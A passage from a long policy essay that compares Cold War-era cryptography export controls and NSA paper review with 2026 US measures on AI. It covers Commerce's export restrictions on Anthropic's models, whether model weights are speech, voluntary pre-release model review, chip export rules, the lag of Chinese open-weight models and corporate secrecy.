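The order's legal basis was weak in several ways. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered all foreign nationals. A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code. According to the Harvard Law Review, Commerce itself had said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not a release.

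Commerce could answer that access is enough to copy a model through distillation, in which a rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. But object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, is a similar case. The regulations exclude it from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some of the model's answers could be exports. If Fable told a foreigner how to build a controlled device, the answer might count as controlled technology. This theory would justify blocking certain answers more easily than blocking every foreign user. He also notes that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring foreign remote access to controlled technology under the export rules, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover such access.

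The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on June 23. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that Commerce soon dropped the licence requirement for a list of organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). A judge may never need to rule on the restrictions now that they are gone.

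Doubts about the government's legal authority therefore did little to protect Anthropic, at least during the 18 days that mattered, as they had done little to protect the speakers in San Diego in 1982. A company may find it harder than a university to defy a threat because it has a business to protect.

### What the encryption cases decided

The Anthropic letter was about access to a running model. Court cases from the 1990s, in which three Americans challenged the export rules on encryption software, are more relevant to published weights.

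Philip Karn wanted to export a disk of encryption programs from Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*. The State Department had already agreed that the printed book, which contained the same code, needed no licence, but it refused to treat the disk the same way. Karn cited the Justice Department's opinions on the arms rules. The U.S. Department of State (1995) replied that the opinions covered only technical data, not working software. It said it controlled the disk because the software "can function to encrypt communications" and a user could easily turn the text files into a working program.

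According to Stay, software developers argued that software was a kind of technical data, so a program anyone could obtain was exempt. The State Department held that the arms list specifically named encryption software, which overrode the exemption. A trial judge dismissed Karn's suit in 1996, reasoning that the government was regulating what the code did rather than what it expressed. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the Commerce Department had by then taken over the rules.

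Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, described an encryption method called Snuffle in an academic paper and two short programs. The State Department told him that the programs needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997), Judge Patel summarised her earlier rulings that source code was speech and that licensing it under the arms rules was an unlawful prior restraint. She then reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's new rules. President Clinton had tried to prevent this by declaring that the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it contained. Patel rejected this argument, partly because the rules treated encryption more harshly than other software. An appeals court agreed with her in 1999, but its ruling never became final.

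Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing the code but required a licence for the electronic version. He sued and lost in the trial court. In April 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges added that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. They sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing rules were lawful.

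These cases helped to establish that "code is speech", in the words of EFF, a digital-rights group that fought the encryption rules in the 1990s, but the appeals courts settled little about licensing. Of their three rulings, only Junger's still stands in favour of code as speech, and a government with a strong enough reason might satisfy its standard.

### Whether weights are speech

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) argued in a comment to the Commerce Department that the government might have to narrow any restrictions on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. CDT and the software organisation Mozilla also led a related comment, which relied on the source-code cases and warned that export controls on published weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". The comments went to NTIA, the Commerce agency that had fought the NSA for a say over cryptography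 in the late 1970s. NTIA's report, *Policy Approaches*, noted the free-speech argument as a view that some commenters held.

An essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, opposes CDT's argument. The main difficulty for CDT is that weights differ from source code, which people write partly for other people to read. Bernstein's programs set out his method almost as clearly as his paper did. Nobody writes a weights file by hand, and a reader who opened one would see billions of numbers. The State Department told Karn that it was regulating a working product, a description that fits weights better than it fitted his disk.

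Still, researchers learn from weights by examining them to find out how a model works, altering them to test ideas, and running the same file to check one another's results. A ban on sharing weights would prevent some of this work even if it didn't restrict papers. That supports CDT's claim about scientific dialogue, though it is a better argument for protecting access to research material than for treating every number in the file as a statement.

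Other writers start from what models produce. A second essay in Lawfare argues that American laws aimed at large language models should face the strictest constitutional test, because such laws regulate "pure speech". The essay doesn't extend this argument to models built to play Go or fold proteins. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues instead that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech and its users have no First Amendment right to receive it. If this is right, a developer can't defend a weights file on the ground that it produces speech. But the argument doesn't refute CDT, because a person who publishes weights does have intentions.

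Recent rulings have not settled whether the First Amendment covers model weights. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's death, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. In 2026 another court temporarily blocked the Pentagon from treating Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". EFF argued in that case that the Pentagon was punishing the company for refusing to let it use the models for autonomous weapons and domestic spying. If Anthropic ultimately won on that argument, the ruling would protect a company's right to disagree with the government but leave the status of its weights open. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) were still asking about that status in April, in *Securing the Weights*.

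### A paper, a code repository and a weights file

Suppose a team at an American company finds a cheaper way to train a language model. The team has a paper describing the method, a repository of source code and the trained model's weights. The table shows roughly how the law would treat each in December 2026.

| | If the team posts it for anyone to read or download | If the team sends it privately to a colleague in China | Claim to be speech |
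|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Outside the export rules | Outside the rules if the authors mean to publish it; otherwise it needs a licence if the technology is controlled | Very strong |
| Code repository | Normally outside the rules | Needs a licence if the code is controlled | Good for source code, though a court would also consider what it does |
| Weights file | Probably outside the rules, as published material | No general licence requirement known, but Commerce can impose one by letter | Unsettled |

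The hardest case is a weights file that the team has announced but not yet posted. The file isn't published until the team posts it, so Commerce might send a letter forbidding its release to foreigners, which in practice would forbid posting it on the Internet. Cryptographers faced the same circular problem with papers in the 1970s. The current rules solve it for a manuscript on its way to a journal, but it is much less clear whether they solve it for weights.

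If Commerce did send such a letter, the team could argue that it was a prior restraint without clear standards or prompt court review, the two safeguards the Justice Department had asked for in 1978. That would be a good argument if weights are speech. Otherwise, the team would have to rely on narrower objections about what the export statute allows.

### Government review before release

Ten days before Commerce wrote to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of new models. A developer may let the government test a powerful model for cybersecurity risks up to 30 days before releasing it. The NSA runs the classified tests, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed within days to take part.

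The order states that it creates no compulsory licence for "the development, publication, release, or distribution of new AI models", as quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that some officials had earlier compared the plan to the approval of new drugs. The disclaimer rules out such an approval process, but it is a weaker safeguard than a statute or a court ruling because a president can replace one executive order with another.

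Several members of Congress want to go further. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. Developers would not need the agency's approval, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, but they would have to hand over the model weights, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. In the House, Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy such models. By September, Senate negotiators had also drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but two weeks later the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

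The next table compares three of these schemes with the review of cryptography papers that the study group proposed in 1981.

| Scheme | What the government sees | Must the developer or author submit it? | Can the government stop release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography review, 1981 | Papers, at the same time as the journal | No | No |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Powerful models, up to 30 days before release | No | No |
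| Warner's bill | Weights and technical details, at least 21 days before release | Yes, with fines of at least $100,000 a day | No |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Not settled | Not settled | Yes |

The NSA is again running a voluntary review, this time of products instead of papers. The new review is in some ways less open than the old one, whose procedures were public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished the detailed framework in August 2026 but didn't publish it. Senator Mark Warner and four other senators had already complained in a letter about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

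George Davida warned in 1981 that a voluntary review might become compulsory. His warning fits AI better than it fitted cryptography. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that Commerce's letter to Anthropic amounted to the mandatory clearance that Trump's order had disclaimed. A developer that knows about the letter may find it harder to decline a voluntary review than Hellman or Rivest would have.

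These schemes are at least weak evidence that today's officials care more about products than papers. Officials ask for models, weights and test results, and there is no well-known proposal to review AI papers before publication. But a published weights file is both a research result and a product, while a cryptography paper was only a research result. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues that developers should have to reduce a model's risks whether or not they publish its weights. A compulsory review along those lines would also cover some academics.

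### Controls on AI chips

The United States also restricts the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The main changes have been:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Commerce begins requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets country-by-country caps on chip exports |
| May 2025 | Commerce moves to withdraw that rule but keeps other chip controls |
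| December 2025 | President Trump says that Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China |
| November 2026 | Commerce tightens the licence requirements and adds rules on remote access |

The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of Nvidia. Before the rule, Chinese firms could rent computing power from data centres abroad without importing chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre now needs a licence to use advanced chips if it supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in, or with a parent company in, China or another country under an American arms embargo.

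The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. American-owned buyers can qualify for an exception. Another part makes it harder for chip factories to show that a design from an unapproved firm falls below the limits. According to Commerce's press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim is to match the rules on remote computing to those on physical shipments.

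The government therefore clearly values its control over exports, but it has enforced that control unevenly. It allowed some H200 sales, then tightened the rules again less than a year later. Officials have treated chip exports partly as a matter of trade, as they eventually did with encryption.

A government that can restrict access to advanced chips has some reason to worry less about published AI research. A foreign engineer could use a paper on RSA with ordinary equipment, but using a paper on training a frontier model requires thousands of those chips.

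No known document shows an American official making this argument. The Anthropic letter also suggests that chip controls haven't been enough for the government, which already had them in June 2026 and still tried to keep foreigners from accessing two models.

### Why chips are not like encryption products

Chip export controls can slow foreign research directly, which encryption licences never did. Encryption licences restricted the products of research, and a cryptographer could work with a pencil and a modest computer, so the NSA couldn't prevent new ideas by controlling exported machines. AI researchers need chips to do their research, and a foreign laboratory that can't get enough of them may run fewer experiments and discover less.

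But controlling chips also gives the government a new reason to care about certain papers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a foreign laboratory has 10,000 advanced chips and would need 20,000 to train a model this year. An American team then publishes a method that halves the computing required. The laboratory can now train the model with the chips it already has, despite the export rule. Publishing a way to train with less computing works like shipping extra chips, and the effect is greatest where the chip controls are working well.

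The argument that hardware controls make papers harmless is therefore strongest for papers that help only those with a great deal of computing power, and weak for papers on efficiency. If officials came to see efficiency papers as a way around the chip rules, they might want to restrict them, but the publication exemption and the First Amendment would be obstacles.

Open weights weaken the chip rules even more directly. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running a single copy, so a laboratory that downloads the weights gets the result of the training without needing the chips used for it. A chip can't be published, as PGP's source code was when MIT Press printed it in a book, but published weights give users abroad some of the chips' value. According to Tech Policy Press, some administration officials have already suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation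 for the alleged distillation of American ones.

Control over chips could also give the government power over research at home. The present rules let American laboratories buy as many chips as they can afford, but Congress could require a licence to use a large number of them inside the United States. Officials could then stop a training run without censoring a paper or deciding whether weights are speech, whereas the NSA had no comparable way to stop a mathematician from working. The November rule already places a similar control on the use of chips abroad, since it restricts whom a data centre may serve as well as where its chips may go.

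## Demand, foreign capability, public opinion and company secrecy in AI

In 1979 American firms exported $1.8 million worth of cipher devices, and the large market that cryptographers and officials discussed was mostly a forecast. AI companies already have customers, as well as foreign rivals that publish finished models. The public distrusts both these companies and the government. But the conditions that helped cryptographers may work differently in AI, because the companies doing frontier research keep much of it secret without a government order.

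### Customers and committed money

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Earlier in the year, when it announced that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, OpenAI said business customers brought in over 40% of its revenue. CTV News reports OpenAI's count of more than two million businesses. All these figures come from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing growth. Most users pay nothing, as ChatGPT had about 50 million subscribers at the time of the earlier announcement, or roughly one for every 18 weekly users. Still, the market plainly exists, whereas historians must reconstruct the encryption market of the 1970s from forecasts and a few export figures.

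Technology companies have also promised to spend heavily. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's count for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which covers data centres, leases and energy. Alphabet's share alone is over $1 trillion. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) describes a Morgan Stanley analysis that found about $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These are obligations a company has taken on but does not yet record as debt. The analysis put debts and leases already on the balance sheets at another $770 billion. The two $3 trillion totals probably overlap heavily, so adding them would be a mistake.

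Committed spending is weaker evidence of demand than the user numbers, because a company that builds a data centre may not have the customers to fill it yet. Encryption firms also invested ahead of demand, and many waited years for buyers. Pierce called public cryptography a growth industry in 1984, about a decade before the Internet gave it a mass market. But the investment in AI is far larger than any in encryption in 1980, and its size matters politically even if it fails. A rule that stopped American companies from selling AI would threaten some of the country's largest firms, along with the builders, landlords and lenders that have contracts with them.

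Demand therefore passes the timing test easily, but what it protects is less clear. Customers want access to a working model, and most can do without the research papers behind it, just as a bank in 1980 could use DES without reading a journal. The Trump administration complained about stifled innovation when it withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a fairly good sign that officials weigh commercial costs. Commerce also lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models after 18 days, though no public document shows that customer complaints were the reason. Both decisions concerned products, so they don't show whether demand would also protect research papers.

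Demand may even discourage publication. Openness helped to sell DES, because buyers trusted a shared cipher that outsiders had failed to break. An AI company gains less by publishing its methods, because customers can judge a model by the work it does, and rivals could use the methods to train a similar model and sell it for less. The Chinese company Moonshot already charges half as much for its Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Commercial demand gives AI companies a strong argument against a government that tries to stop them selling, but little reason to fight for the freedom to publish.

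### How far behind foreign laboratories are

The most capable open-weight models are now Chinese, so they are a convenient measure of what researchers outside the United States can do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on an index of standard tests. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

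The lag has gone up and down without a clear trend. Raschka counted 71 days when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out in November. The early open models were much further behind. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives Meta's Llama 2 a combined score of 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a later comparison, DeepSeek V3 came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

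Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine benchmarks with public questions and eight with private questions, and finds a much larger gap on the private ones.

| Source | What it compares with the best closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese open-weight leader, on December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
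| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the American open-weight leader, on the same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | The most capable open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Developers can tune a model to questions they have already seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide. However, that analysis seems to date from spring 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did unusually well when it appeared in October. According to Willison, Artificial Analysis, the firm whose index Raschka uses, scored it above the leading models from OpenAI and Google and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. These comparisons may also understate the American lead, as Raschka also points out, because they leave out models that companies use only in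 private.

A short lag doesn't prove that Chinese laboratories could have made the same progress alone. They can read American papers, and American officials allege that some of them have distilled American models. The Europeans who met in Bavaria in 1982 similarly spent much of their time on two American systems, DES and RSA. But training a large model also takes engineering skill that can't be learned entirely from papers. The Chinese laboratories also publish their models' weights, whereas GCHQ kept its public-key methods secret.

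Researchers are harder to assign to a country than models are. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), from the think tank MacroPolo, found that 42% of authors at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, worked in the United States and 28% in China, but that 47% had taken their first degrees in China. The Chinese share may have changed since then. American AI companies also employ foreigners, including the Anthropic staff whom Commerce's June letter covered.

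### China's shortage of computing power

Chinese laboratories have far fewer advanced chips than American ones. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in China. They used the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's chip sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate is about 113,000 working chips, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The largest site in the world, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity.

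The estimate is rough, ranging from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even at the top of that range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which they expect to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

Electricity is a smaller problem for China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of China's data centres at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States, although published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. These figures include all data centres, and many may hold few AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Huawei's main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and Epoch AI doesn't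 expect Chinese factories to close the gap by 2030.

Chinese laboratories are months behind American ones in published models and years behind in chips. They may have found ways to get more out of each chip, in which case American secrecy would do little to hold them back. They may also be saving effort by copying American methods and distilling American models, which secrecy could make harder. Both are probably true to some extent, but nobody outside the laboratories knows how much each contributes.

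The NSA's failed draft law would have allowed restrictions lasting up to five years. When a rival matches a model's scores within a year, most secrets about how to train it are unlikely to stay valuable that long. A method that worked only with enormous numbers of chips might be an exception, but a rival without those chips could make little use of it anyway.

Foreign capability is a better argument for openness in AI than it was in cryptography. In 1981 the NSA could still hope that friendly governments would restrain their own cryptographers, but the US government can't hope for the same from China. Chinese companies don't depend on American customers either. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Most published AI research would also stay open under the 1982 Academy panel's test, because the United States and its friends are not the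 only source of it.

But officials may draw the opposite conclusion. They tightened the chip rules because they regard China as a capable competitor, and a small American lead can seem more worth protecting than a large one. In 1980 the NSA feared that American papers would educate countries with weak codes. A similar fear about AI would concern a country already close behind, and it could persist long after secrecy stopped being useful.

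### Whom the public distrusts

In 1977, reporters had a simple story about a secret agency pressuring professors. The press was still suspicious of the government in 1981, when the Christian Science Monitor reported the views of science advisers who wanted a "clean separation" between funding research and handling national security and feared that secrecy in mathematics would spread to other fields.

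With AI, many Americans distrust companies as well as the government. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that about six in ten adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about as many doubted that companies would develop it responsibly. Asked to choose, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far. So people who distrust the government may still want it to do more.

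Votes and lawsuits in late 2026 were mostly directed at companies. On November 3 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and Political Wire reported that they opposed the data centres in nearly every case. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so the results are poor evidence of what people think about AI research. Eight state attorneys general brought a complaint more directly about AI against OpenAI on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press, they alleged that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

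The government has had bad publicity too. The R Street Institute criticised its June letter to Anthropic, and EFF defended the company against the Pentagon. In those disputes Anthropic, somewhat like Hellman, was the target of an official who seemed to have gone too far. But many of the critics objected to how officials had used their power and did not want to reduce it. Senator Mark Warner, for example, complained about opaque oversight but has also proposed compulsory government access to models.

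Newspaper stories helped cryptographers most when some official already wanted to support them, as at the National Science Foundation in 1980. A frontier AI company would find that kind of help harder to get because it is rich, many voters dislike its data centres, and an official who wants to control it can point to polls in which most people worry about too little regulation. A university researcher whom the government stopped from publishing would get more sympathy, but officials haven't been trying to stop professors from publishing AI papers.

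Distrust of AI companies isn't support for secrecy either. The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about ChatGPT's dangers, and people who believe the accusation are likely to want more disclosure. Public anger could help a government inspect AI companies, but it would be much less helpful in stopping research from being published.

### Companies that withhold their own work

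Stanford's lawyer helped Hellman find a way to publish. A researcher at a frontier AI company usually has to persuade an employer first, and the employer has good reasons to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its checks on research papers and was holding some generative AI papers for six months, three times the longest delay that Adleman's 1980 grant allowed.

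Companies also restrict their models. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic announced one model under two names. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic thus decides which customers may have a sensitive product, as the State Department did for cipher machines. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

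The Christian Science Monitor recalled in its 1981 editorial that atomic scientists had stopped publishing basic research as war approached, before the government recognised its importance. The newspaper saw no such urgency in cryptology. The atomic scientists gave up public credit for their discoveries and gained little in return, but an AI company that withholds a method may also be protecting its profits. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much of the company's caution is about safety.

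Universities and companies still publish papers, and some companies also release model weights, as Amazon did with Ergo on December 1, 2026. But the companies that release weights tend to be those with less to lose. A company that is behind can win users this way, while the leader would give up its advantage. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2, a proprietary model, had the highest score on Raschka's chart, and the leading open-weight developers were at least three months behind.

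In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute over information shared outside the company. It cited a "breach of trust" over the handling of sensitive information. All three dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he had heard that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the researchers wrote that they feared what the company said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

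The law that protected Hellman would be little help in a dispute like this one. The First Amendment limits what the government can do, and a private employer can generally enforce its own rules on confidential information. The Justice Department's opinions of 1978 and 1981 would help a company that Commerce had ordered not to publish, but not an employee whose own company had forbidden publication.

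Even in the 1970s, the NSA apparently had more success when a researcher had a cautious employer. Scientists at Sandia and Bell Laboratories, for example, withdrew papers. Frontier AI researchers are in a position closer to theirs than to Hellman's. An official who wanted to keep a method unpublished could speak to a few executives, who might already have commercial reasons to agree. There would be no order for a court to review, and the public might never find out. There is no known case of this in AI, though a successful request would leave little trace.

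Company secrecy also gives officials a problem the NSA didn't have with professors. The NSA could learn what academic cryptographers had discovered by reading their papers, but officials can't read research that a company has never published. This may be why President Trump's order and Warner's bill are mostly about access to models. Companies may resist giving that access more than they would resist a request to publish less.

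### Whether voluntary review could work for AI

Wallerstein doubted that other sciences could copy the cryptographers' arrangement, because it relied on unusual features of their field. The National Academies panel agreed that the arrangement was "unlikely to be applicable" elsewhere, but recommended considering it wherever the right conditions existed. AI papers and frontier AI models meet these conditions to very different degrees.

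| Condition | Cryptography in 1982 | AI papers | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few researchers | A few dozen, most of them working colleagues | Probably tens of thousands | Many researchers, but only a handful of companies |
| Small output | Under 100 papers a year | More than 21,000 submissions to one conference in 2025 | Probably dozens of important releases a year |
| One expert agency | The NSA | None | The NSA, for classified cybersecurity tests |
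| Few problem cases | 2 of about 46 papers | Unknown | Unknown, but companies already restrict some models |

The conference in the table is NeurIPS, whose organisers accepted more than 5,000 of the papers. If a government reviewer needed one working day per submission, reviewing all 21,000 would take about 95 people working 220 days a year, all with enough expertise to recognise a dangerous result. If the NSA's rate of two problems in 46 papers held for AI, they would also have to negotiate over about 900 papers. That rate is only an illustration, since the NSA was looking for threats to its own work and there is no agreed definition of a dangerous AI paper. NeurIPS is also only one of several large AI conferences, and many authors post their papers online before any conference accepts them.

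Reviewers would also need to agree with authors about the dangers. According to Technology's Stories, the cryptography study group had "a shared technical understanding" of the research, along with a political compromise. Technology's Stories counts 25 papers submitted by 1982 and Wallerstein counts about 46, but either number was small enough for the two sides to discuss each paper in detail. AI researchers and officials have less common ground. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic and a former White House official disagreed about whether a tester's findings about Fable were serious.

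Even the NSA had trouble recognising an important idea, as when its reviewers passed over Rivest's grant application. Wallerstein reports that the agency expected the danger of a "blockbuster" paper to grow as commercial interest drew more researchers into the field. Commercial interest has drawn far more researchers into AI. Reviewers might not recognise an important paper among thousands of others until someone had used it to train a better model.

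Frontier models are much closer to what Wallerstein had in mind. Training one costs so much that only a handful of companies can do it, and officials can test a few dozen models in a year. The NSA used to complain that journals received papers at the same time as the agency. Trump's order also deals with that problem, because a developer can give officials up to 30 days with a model before release.

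The two cases still differ because a cryptography paper had little effect until other people read it, while a company can use a new model for its own research for months before deciding to release it. A review just before release would miss this internal use. The NSA's expertise in codebreaking and computer security may also be of little use in judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

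Foreign developers are another gap, because a Chinese company such as Moonshot has no reason to submit its models to the NSA. If American companies agreed to hold back a capability that officials thought dangerous, a Chinese laboratory might publish weights with similar capability within a year, and perhaps within three months. Officials could use the delay to repair vulnerable software or prepare other defences, but they would already have to know what to prepare for.
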